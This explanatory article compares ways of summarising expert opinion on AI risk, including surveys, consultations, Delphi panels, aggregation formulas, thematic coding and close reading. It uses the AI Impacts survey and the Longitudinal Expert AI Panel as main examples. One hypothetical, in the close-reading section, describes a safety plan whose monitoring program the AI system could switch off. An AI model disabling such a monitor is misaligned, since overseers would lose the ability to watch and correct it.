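# Interpretive and statistical ways of summarising expert opinion on AI risk

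## What is being summarised and by which methods

Expert opinion on AI risk consists of the judgments of researchers, engineers, economists and policy specialists about the harm artificial intelligence could do, from fraud and lost jobs to the deaths of millions of people. Governments and research groups collect these judgments because most of the events in question have not happened yet, so there is little data on them. A survey can bring in thousands of answers, and a public consultation can bring in ten thousand comments, many of them from people who are not experts. Few ministers or journalists read such material in full. They read a synthesis, which is a shorter account of many individual opinions.

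Analysts commonly summarise expert opinion on AI risk in four ways. They can combine the numbers experts gave using a fixed formula (statistical aggregation). They can read the answers closely and write down what the experts mean and why (interpretive synthesis). They can label passages with themes and count the labels (thematic coding). Or they can use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to extract, sort and summarise the texts in a sequence of steps (a language model pipeline). Before analysts apply any of these methods, someone has to decide whom to ask and in what form.

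### Three kinds of source

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions, or one of a few variants, and people usually answer by ticking an option, choosing a point on a scale or typing a number. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones and how likely very bad outcomes were. Shared questions make the answers easy to count and compare, but people can only respond to what the researchers thought to ask.

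A docket is the full set of comments that a government receives when it asks the public for views on a policy. NITRD, the US federal programme for computing research, has put online 10,068 responses to the government's 2025 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anyone can comment, and they choose their own subject, length and tone. A docket can therefore contain concerns that no survey designer would have listed, but the comments don't answer a common question on which they could be compared.

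Elicitation is a structured way of getting judgments from people chosen for their knowledge. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", often as probabilities. He warns against treating it as a low-cost replacement for research. *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who gave forecasts in monthly surveys, with written reasons known as rationales. A Delphi study is an elicitation in rounds. The experts stay anonymous, see the group's combined answers after each round and may then change their own, as *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) explains.

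### Who answers

People decide for themselves whether to fill in a questionnaire or write to a ministry, and those who do may think differently from those who don't. This self-selection happens before any synthesis begins, so none of the four methods can recover opinions that nobody submitted.

A low response rate is the usual warning sign for surveys, but the rate depends on which responses are counted. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 questionnaires started by the 99,516 people invited, all of whom had published AI papers. Respondents completed 5,318 questionnaires, and the team analysed 4,260, or about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts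 paid its respondents and O'Donovan and colleagues did not, which probably explains some of the gap between the two surveys.

A low response rate distorts the result only if responding is correlated with opinion. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this correlation is weak for the survey's best-known finding, a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same 5% median as the whole group, which is stronger evidence against the claim that worried researchers were heavily overrepresented.

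Some questions remain about who is missing from the survey. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the base rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the two gaps bias the overall result in opposite directions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys probably attract junior people with less email to answer. She also named the leading venues for work on AI and ethics. None of the six venues the survey used specialises in that field, so an ethics researcher who publishes only in the venues she named would not have been invited.

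Smaller surveys have the same difficulty and less data to check for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts with an estimated response rate of 10%, and its author acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Organisers of an elicitation choose their experts, which gives them more control but brings in their own contacts and tastes. Beiderbeck and colleagues approached 21 people for the interviews that opened their Delphi study of European football during the pandemic, and 71% agreed. They credit personal networks for the speed and high response, but warn that people in a close network may think alike. Murphy and colleagues found that about 28% of respondents on their AI panel had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risk, compared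 with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Giving respondents with Effective Altruism ties less weight left the combined forecasts much the same. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also let people nominate themselves through a public form for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. They caution that these volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general.

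Dockets are the most exposed to self-selection because they are open to everyone. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three national consultations on AI, sorting commenters by how they described themselves.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models whose weights anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
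| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Comments received | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 of 447 | 241 of 326 | 1 of 73 |
| Firms or private sector | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profits or civil society | 65 | 17 | 3 |

Less than 0.01% of the population submitted comments in each of the three countries, Australia, Colombia and the United States. Who commented seems to have depended a good deal on how the government sought comments. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the call for comments, and closed the form after little more than a week. More than half of the 73 responses came from academia. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration posted nine main questions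 with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Its outreach consisted of little more than a formal notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Australia allowed two months, published a discussion paper, and held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables. Its consultation also overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully reclaimed welfare payments, and Aaronson and Moreno suspect that the scandal made people more willing to take part.

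The three cases differ in subject, timing and publicity, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Their categories also differ: the Colombian form asked people for their sector, so a professor writing on her own behalf would appear under academia there and quite possibly under individuals in the United States. A statement such as "74% of commenters were individuals" describes the people who commented, and it would be a mistake to treat their views as those of Americans in general or of experts.

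### Four methods on six answers

Suppose an organiser asks six experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster killing more than a million people by 2050, and why. The answers below are invented.

| Expert | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Regulators will step in after the first serious accident, as they did with aircraft. |
| B | 2% | The systems are unreliable, and nobody sensible will put them in charge of anything vital. |
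| C | 5% | A small group could use AI to design a deadly virus. |
| D | 5% | Poor countries will run hospitals and power grids on systems that nobody has tested there. |
| E | 10% | Companies are racing, so they cut safety tests, and some of what they release will help people make weapons. |
| F | 60% | We are building something more capable than ourselves, with no proven way to switch it off. |

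Statistical aggregation uses only the middle column. The mean is 13.8%, which is higher than five of the six experts' answers. The median, the midpoint when the answers are put in order, is 5%. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the same formulas work for six thousand answers or for next year's panel. Aggregation discards the experts' reasons, so it treats C and D as identical although they have quite different disasters in mind. The choice of formula also matters a lot here. Without F, the mean would fall to 4.6%, while the median would stay at 5% whether F had answered 11% or 100%.

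Interpretive synthesis starts from the right-hand column. A careful reader might write that these experts disagree mainly about human restraint: A and B trust regulators and users to hold back, D and E expect haste and neglect, C fears people who want to do harm, and F believes that restraint would come too late. This account explains why the numbers differ, which no average can do, and it includes F's argument regardless of how many people share it. But it tells the audience little about how common each view is. A second reader might just as reasonably organise the answers around accidents and attacks, and the only way to judge between the two accounts is to reread the answers.

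For thematic coding, the analyst first writes a codebook, a list of themes with a definition and a rule of use for each. The codebook might have four themes: "restraint will work" (A and B), "deliberate misuse" (C and E), "hasty deployment" (D and E) and "loss of control" (F). The first three themes get two marks each and the last gets one, which makes seven in total because E's answer fits two themes. Another person can apply the same codebook and see whether the labels agree, which makes the result easier to check than an essay. But the codebook has no theme for poor countries, so D's main point is recorded only as "hasty deployment". F's 60% counts as one mark, just as A's 1% would.

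In a language model pipeline, one step might extract the probability and the main claim from each answer, another might group similar claims, and a last one might write the summary. The summary could read: "Most experts consider such a disaster unlikely because regulators and users will act with care. Some worry about engineered viruses and commercial pressure, and one sees loss of control as a serious danger." This keeps both numbers and reasons in some form, and the process would need little extra human work for ten thousand answers. But the summary contains an easily missed mistake, because four of the six experts gave 5% or less and only A and B gave care as their reason. D is missing again, and this time there is no codebook to show why.

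Projects often mix the methods. O'Donovan and colleagues read free-text answers, coded them by hand and then analysed the counts statistically. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts histograms of the ratings next to summaries of the written rationales.

### Minority views, outliers and curator bias

A minority view is a position held by a small share of the people consulted. An outlier is an answer far from the others in value or content, whether or not any recognisable group holds it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and F might well be both among the six answers.

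A minority view is different from an outlier. Suppose the organiser now asks 200 experts. Twelve of them share D's worry about poor countries, a minority view, and give unremarkable figures between 2% and 8%. Another expert types 95 when she means 0.95, producing an outlier that doesn't reflect her view. An analyst who deletes extreme values will rightly remove the typing error, but the same rule would also remove F's estimate. The twelve experts' figures can all stay in the data while the summary leaves out their argument.

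According to *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, disagreement on a panel can form a few clusters of opinion, each held by a distinct community, and pressing for agreement risks stifling those communities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined minorities in two ways, by asking participants and by using software to detect outliers. These methods may identify different people, since someone can feel outnumbered but write a typical answer.

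The curator is the person or people who write the questions, select the material, choose the method or write the summary. Curator bias is a systematic difference between the summary and the opinions that comes from those choices, and it does not require bad faith. Someone who reports the mean of the six answers will consistently make the panel look more worried than someone who reports the median, though both calculations are correct. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), published by the US think tank IFP, singled out 721 submissions from organisations, out of the 10,068 in the AI Action Plan docket, as the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas. That filter is sensible for finding proposals, but it would bias a summary that claimed to describe what the public thinks.

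Defenders of the four methods disagree on three points. The first is whether a summary preserves minority views and outliers. People who favour close reading say that a formula hides a good argument if few people make it, while people who favour formulas reply that a reader can just as easily overlook or exaggerate it. The second is how much the curator's choices affect the result, and whether a fixed formula or a written codebook limits those choices or mostly moves them to an earlier stage, where they are harder to see. The third is accuracy. If many experts make different mistakes, combining their estimates should cancel some of the errors, but if they share the same training, sources and blind spots, the combined figure may contain the same mistake and appear more certain.

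## Combining expert estimates into one figure

The case for using a formula is largely procedural. When an analyst reports a median, readers know how she combined the answers, and a critic with the same data will get the same number. She can't quietly give extra weight to an expert she admires or skip one whose argument irritated her, and a doctoral student's 5% counts as much as a famous professor's. If the same people answer again next year and the median moves, their answers must have changed. Two written summaries a year apart may differ because the experts changed their minds or because a different person wrote the second one.

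### Evidence that rules outperform judgment

Psychologists have argued about formulas and judgment since 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl studied how best to predict what will happen to a person, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, a student will pass a course or a patient will recover. He separated collecting the information from combining it. A clinician may learn things in an interview that a questionnaire would miss, but either a person or a formula can then turn those facts into a prediction. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

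Meehl also described the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would overrule the formula. Similarly, one expert on a panel might give a rationale that undermines everyone else's estimate. Meehl later answered, in a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and lose more accuracy than they gain.

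*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, pooling 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two did about equally well in the rest. The gap remained for more experienced clinicians and was wider when clinicians had interview material.

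An analyst who must weigh many expert answers in her head is in much the same position as Meehl's clinician, but the evidence from those studies only partly applies to her. The researchers knew what had happened to the prisoners and patients, and they could often fit the formula to past cases. There is no record of AI catastrophes to fit a formula to. Dawes partly met this difficulty in 1979, when he showed that formulas with equal weights, which are not fitted to data, also tended to beat human judges. A plain average of expert opinions is one such formula. However, Dawes could still check his predictions against outcomes. For AI risk, this research is a good reason to distrust an analyst's unaided weighing of the answers, but it gives little guidance on which formula should replace it.

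### The main formulas

Write p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the probabilities that n experts give to the same event. The mean, which statisticians also call the linear opinion pool, adds them up and divides by the number of experts:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If you think one of the experts has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that expert, then the mean of their estimates is your own probability of the event.

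The median is the middle answer, or the average of the two middle answers when the number of answers, n, is even. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst drops the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the remaining n − 2k.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

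o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o / (1 + o)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, so ratios between estimates matter more than differences. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 1%, although the first is less than one percentage point and the second is nine.

Extremising takes a combined estimate and pushes it further from 50%, by raising the odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

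extremised odds = o^a

Experts may each hold a different piece of the evidence, which is a reason to extremise their average, or move it further from 50%. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each then sees separate evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each will say 80%, so their average is 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues made this argument in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). The argument fails if the experts have all read the same papers, because extremising then counts the same evidence several times. Extremising also requires the analyst to choose how far to move the average, and on questions with known outcomes she would choose the amount that had worked best.

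Performance weighting gives up equal treatment. The best-known version comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Cooke's experts answer some seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't, by giving a range of values with probabilities attached. The analyst scores each expert on calibration (C), which measures whether the true answers fall inside the stated ranges about as often as they should, and on information (I), which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The others get a weight in proportion to C × I, and the analyst takes a weighted average:

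pooled estimate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Seed questions are easy to find for a type of pipe that has failed many times, but they are much harder to justify for human extinction, because the analyst has to assume that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real one. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting study on AI and other major risks that found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs.

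### One panel, several answers

Suppose five experts give the probability of some AI catastrophe as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The table shows the combined estimate under each formula. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest answers, and the extremised version uses a = 1.5, chosen only for illustration. The last two columns show the results when only one answer changes.

| Formula | Original panel | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 90% becomes 99.9999% |
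|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.2% | 21.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 1.4% | 36.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 1.3% | 0.2% | 30.0% |

The mean depends mostly on the expert who gave 90%. She contributes 18 of the 21.2 percentage points, and without her the mean would be 4.0%. The most sceptical expert has almost no influence. If he lowered his estimate a thousandfold, the mean would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points. So when most estimates are close to zero, as they usually are for catastrophes, a few high estimates affect the mean much more than a very low one does. That is reasonable for someone who thinks each expert has a one in five chance of being right, since the one high estimate then accounts for most of the risk.

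The median stays the same if either dissenter gives a more extreme answer, but it rises to 8% if the middle expert changes her answer from 5% to 8%. The trimmed mean excludes the two dissenters and averages the other three answers of 1%, 5% and 10%. It leaves the dissenters out whether their answers were mistakes or honest opinions.

The geometric mean of odds happens to give the same 5.3% as the trimmed mean on the original panel. The 90% and 10% answers have odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, which cancel when multiplied, so the combined estimate depends on the 0.1%, 1% and 5% answers. Because the formula works with ratios, an expert who is nearly certain in either direction has a strong effect on the result. The sceptic's thousandfold change divides the combined odds by the fifth root of 1,000, which is about four. The alarmed expert's change from 90% to 99.9999% multiplies her odds by about 111,000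 and raises the estimate to 36.2%.

That is a good feature if the expert has evidence that the catastrophe is a one-in-a-million event, because the others should then take notice. But many people who type 0.0001% probably just mean "basically impossible" and would have been as happy to type 0.1%. An answer of exactly 0% is a bigger problem because it makes the whole product zero, whatever the other four experts think. Analysts who use this formula on survey data therefore replace zeros with some small number, and their choice can change the result a great deal.

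Extremising moves an estimate further from 50%. Here it lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 1.3%, so despite its name it makes the panel look less worried. Under performance weighting, the estimate depends on which experts did well on the seed questions. If the experts who gave 1%, 5% and 10% got weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would be 4%. If the alarmed expert, who gave 90%, had done best and got a weight of 0.5, and the other three got 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, it would be 48.1%.

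Mathematicians have also compared the formulas for consistency, and no formula is best in every respect. Suppose all five experts learn of an incident that doubles their odds of a catastrophe. It shouldn't matter whether the analyst combines the old answers and then doubles the odds, or lets the experts update and then combines the new answers. With the geometric mean of odds, she gets 10.0% either way. With the mean, she gets 35.0% if she combines first and 24.9% if the experts update first.

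When experts divide 100% among several outcomes, the mean works better than the median because the means still add up to 100%. Suppose three experts give slow, moderate and rapid AI progress 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60. The means are 30, 40 and 30, which add up to 100, while the medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to 70. Murphy and colleagues normally report medians, but they use means for their two questions of this kind to keep the total at 100%. One result was the widely quoted 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, for which the median was 20%. Critics have disputed what the 23% means because of how the question was worded.

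### The gap between median and mean in the AI Impacts survey

Real panels can show a similar gap between the mean and the median. The 2023 AI Impacts survey followed rounds in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues expanded it from two publication venues to six, which gave them about four times as many participants as in 2022. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to random subsets of the 2,778 respondents, so each result is usually based on fewer people.

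The survey's well-known 5% median for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power comes from one of several extinction questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also gives a mean of 16.2% for that question, from 1,321 answers.

The gap between the median and the mean comes from high estimates in the upper half of the sample. The lower half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so their average was between 0% and 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the upper half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%. Reporting only the median hides these higher estimates, while reporting only the mean makes a risk of about one in six look typical, although most researchers gave a lower figure.

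A third option is to report the share of respondents whose estimates reach some threshold. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. A single average would not show that many researchers take both possibilities seriously.

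In the same survey, Grace and colleagues combined answers about dates differently. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone, such as a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within twenty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, which is the linear pool applied to whole distributions. Half the respondents were given the years and supplied the probabilities, and the other half did the reverse. The analysts weighted the two halves equally because they didn't know which format was more accurate.

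The combined 2023 curve, based on 1,714 answers, gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060. The curve's height in any year is the mean of the individual probabilities for that year, so "10% by 2027" could come from every researcher giving 10%, or from one in ten being certain and the rest giving zero. The uncertainty band around the 2023 curve was narrower than the one for 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that this was because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average, not because the researchers agreed more closely.

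In March 2026 Kestin and Soares still used the 2023 round as their benchmark for AI researchers. They adapted its question for the audience of a public lecture at Harvard, where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Only 10 of the 89 people who answered both before and after the lecture rated their own knowledge as expert level, so the answers are mostly the opinions of members of the public who chose to attend. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

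The median can exaggerate a shift in opinion when answers are grouped into wide bands. A lecture audience chose among seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysts treated each answer as the midpoint of its band. After the lecture, the median rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 had not changed their answer. The median rose so much because the middle response was now in the next band up, whose midpoint was 20 points higher.

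### Disagreement and uncertainty in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A median of single answers can't show how sure each expert is. For questions about quantities, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel therefore asks its 339 experts for a 25th percentile (the value they think the result has a one in four chance of falling below), a 50th percentile and a 75th percentile. One question was about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report several summaries of the experts' answers, and each one describes something different.

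| Summary of the experts' answers | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 50th percentiles | 18% | The middle expert's central forecast |
| Middle half of the 50th percentiles | 9% to 30% | How far experts differ from each other |
| Medians of the 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% and 28% | How unsure a typical expert is |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both combined |

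In the panel's reports, "the median expert" is a median taken separately for each question, not a particular person. The expert in the middle on work hours may be near the top on electricity use. The phrase "the median expert gives a 25% chance" refers to the median of all the experts' 25th percentiles.

To build the pooled distribution, Murphy and colleagues first fit a curve to each expert's three percentiles. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on only one side. They then mix the curves, giving each expert a weight, and draw random samples from the mixture. The experts gave no estimates below their 25th or above their 75th percentile, so the tails of the pooled distribution depend on the type of curve, and the paper warns that results there may be less reliable. It also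 notes that such pooling isn't necessarily the best way to get an accurate forecast, and uses it here to show the full spread of views.

The law of total variance then divides that spread into two parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for a pooled distribution of some quantity X it satisfies

Var(X) = E[Var(X | expert)] + Var(E[X | expert])

The first term of the pooled variance is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures uncertainty within forecasters. The second is the variance of the experts' means, which measures disagreement between them. For example, if one expert expects a figure of 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average variance within forecasters is 25. Each mean is 10 points from their midpoint of 20%, so the variance between forecasters is 100. The pooled variance is 125, of which 80% is disagreement.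 If both experts instead expect 20%, each with a variance of 125, the pooled variance is still 125, but all of it is uncertainty within forecasters.

Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from individual forecasters' uncertainty and 51% from differences between their mean forecasts. The split varies by question. For AI-assisted work hours, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution grew from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share from individual uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, individual uncertainty accounted for 41% of the variation for 2030 and 48% for 2040.

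A similar calculation can show what the experts disagree about, if the organisers plan the questions for it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth and other measures under each scenario. Two economists might both give rapid progress a 25% chance, but one might expect 3% growth in that case and the other 10%. The analysis suggested that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was, as in this example, about the economic effects of AI progress rather than its speed. An analyst reading essays might have reached the same conclusion, but would have struggled to measure how much of the disagreement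 each cause explained.

Even a transparent formula depends on decisions about the data. Murphy and colleagues set values outside the possible range to the nearest limit, removed forecasts whose percentiles were in the wrong order, and raised forecasts of AI's score on a mathematics test if they were below the score it had already reached. These steps affected less than 1% of forecasts. The researchers also excluded two experts and 35 members of the public who had answered unusually fast and written almost nothing. None of these rules would catch someone entering 95 instead of 0.95, because 95 is a possible percentage. Such errors are one reason to prefer a median.

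The organisers dropped one question, on AI in school classrooms, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Combining their answers with a formula would have hidden this difference.

The formula doesn't count every expert's answer equally. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, and the analysts give each group a quarter of the total weight to stop the largest from dominating. Considering only this adjustment, a policy specialist's answer counts for a little over half as much as an economist's. The weights are public, so anyone who disagrees with them can argue for others.

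### The panel's later surveys

The panel's repeated surveys, called waves, can show how opinions change. In the spring of 2026 it repeated a question from its first wave, in the summer of 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. People had dropped out in the meantime (23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first), so a change in the average could reflect a change in who was answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) therefore compares the answers of only the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) who responded both times. On a scale where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 10 for something like the rise of humans, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

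These averages don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The organisers defined this as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Asked when the panel would reach that agreement if it did, the experts gave a median year of 2050. Someone who gave exactly these two answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), not 50%.

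Wave 9, also in 2026, came closest to the subject of the AI Impacts extinction question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panellists judged the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, from any source, and the likelihood of one caused directly by AI. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announces a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, gives the experts' chance of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures are lower than the 5% from AI Impacts but aren't comparable with it, because the AI Impacts question had no deadline, included a permanent loss of human power without mass deaths, and went to AI researchers only. The announcement also sets the experts' figures beside an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25% chance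 of human extinction, which is a different event from those in both surveys.

Short summaries of the waves have drawn criticism too. Good Judgment, the company that manages the pool of superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's post on Wave 5 leaves out nuance found in the full report. Wave 5 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, so the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

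### What happens to the written reasons

A formula can't combine reasons, so the panel handles them separately. In the first three waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words to explain their forecasts, but most of those words did not come from experts. Murphy and colleagues attribute over 460,000 words to experts, over 600,000 to experts and superforecasters together, and the rest to about 1,400 members of the public.

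The paper condenses these rationales into a short list of themes for each question. Under each theme, it contrasts people who gave high forecasts with people who gave low ones and quotes a few of them. For the question of how well AI will do on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the themes include recent progress, training data, and whether AI companies have enough reason to keep improving at mathematics. High forecasters expected synthetic data to drive further gains, while low forecasters thought good human-written mathematics was too scarce. For self-driving taxis, the themes include the technology's readiness, local weather, regulation, and resistance from drivers.

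This format ties each argument to a number, which is an advantage over an ordinary essay. A reader can see that people who expected slow growth in self-driving taxis tended to worry about snow, and can judge whether that worry justifies the lower figure. But unlike the medians, the themes don't come from a fixed formula. The analyses credit points to "many" or "some" respondents without giving a count, so readers can't tell whether ten people or a hundred made an argument. They also often refer only to "high-forecast respondents" and "low-forecast respondents", which can leave it unclear whether an expert or a member of the public made the argument. The organisers do score rationales, using both human and language model judges, but they do so to award prizes for quality, and they keep the criteria secret so that respondents can't tailor their rationales to them.

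The organisers once used written answers to design a numerical question. In Wave 1 they asked an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI systems, and turned the answers into a list of options, including made-up information, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In Wave 2 they asked what share of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each one was a serious limitation. They could then apply the usual formulas to the answers, but the results left out any limitation that wasn't on the list.

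Forecasters' written reasons matter most when their numbers agree. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth about $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that forecasters who agreed about the direction of change could disagree deeply about its causes. Some attributed the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

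## Close reading

Forecasters who agree on a number for opposite reasons may disagree as soon as the news changes. After a market crash, those who attribute AI companies' high valuations to a bubble would cut their forecasts, while those who based theirs on expectations for AI agents might not. In an interpretive synthesis, an analyst records reasons like these, usually after rereading everything the experts wrote or said.

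The main argument for close reading is that a point's importance doesn't depend on how many people make it. Suppose 199 experts on a panel of 200 expect an AI company's safety plan to work, but the other has noticed that the plan relies on a monitoring program the AI system has permission to switch off. A careful reader would put her point at the top of the summary, whereas an average would give her view a weight of one in 200 and a table of common themes would probably leave it out.

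Readers can also pick up meanings that get lost when someone turns a passage into a number or a label. An expert who writes "I'm not worried, as long as nobody connects these systems to the power grid" sounds calm, but her answer is a warning if a utility company has already connected them. Another expert writes sarcastically that AI companies will of course police themselves, just as the banks did before 2008, and a hurried coder could record this as support for self-regulation.

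### The US rule on significant comments

American law applies a similar principle when federal agencies make rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. The Act doesn't explicitly require the agency to reply, but the courts do, as the law professor Ronald Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*.

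In 1977 a federal appeals court decided *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products*, a case about Food and Drug Administration rules for smoking fish, which were meant to prevent botulism. The agency had not answered a comment that the required process would ruin smoked whitefish as a product. The court held that it was not rational to leave vital questions of this kind "completely unanswered". For decades judges treated such silence as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. The Supreme Court went further in 2015, writing in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to "consider and respond to significant comments". That case was about another matter and the Court mentioned the duty only in passing, but appeals courts have relied on the sentence since.

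Agencies have no matching duty to count votes. In *SSA Reveals that Comments Can Be Votes After All!*, the law professor Michael Herz describes the traditional view that officials gather information and arguments and then apply their own expertise, however many commenters were for or against. On this view, officials who gave in to the majority would not be doing their job. Herz knew of one agency that had openly given in. In 2018 the Social Security Administration proposed to end people's right to refuse a hearing by video. Commenters objected almost unanimously, and the agency kept the right while insisting that its proposal had been sound. Herz doubts that a court would usually accept such opposition as a reason.

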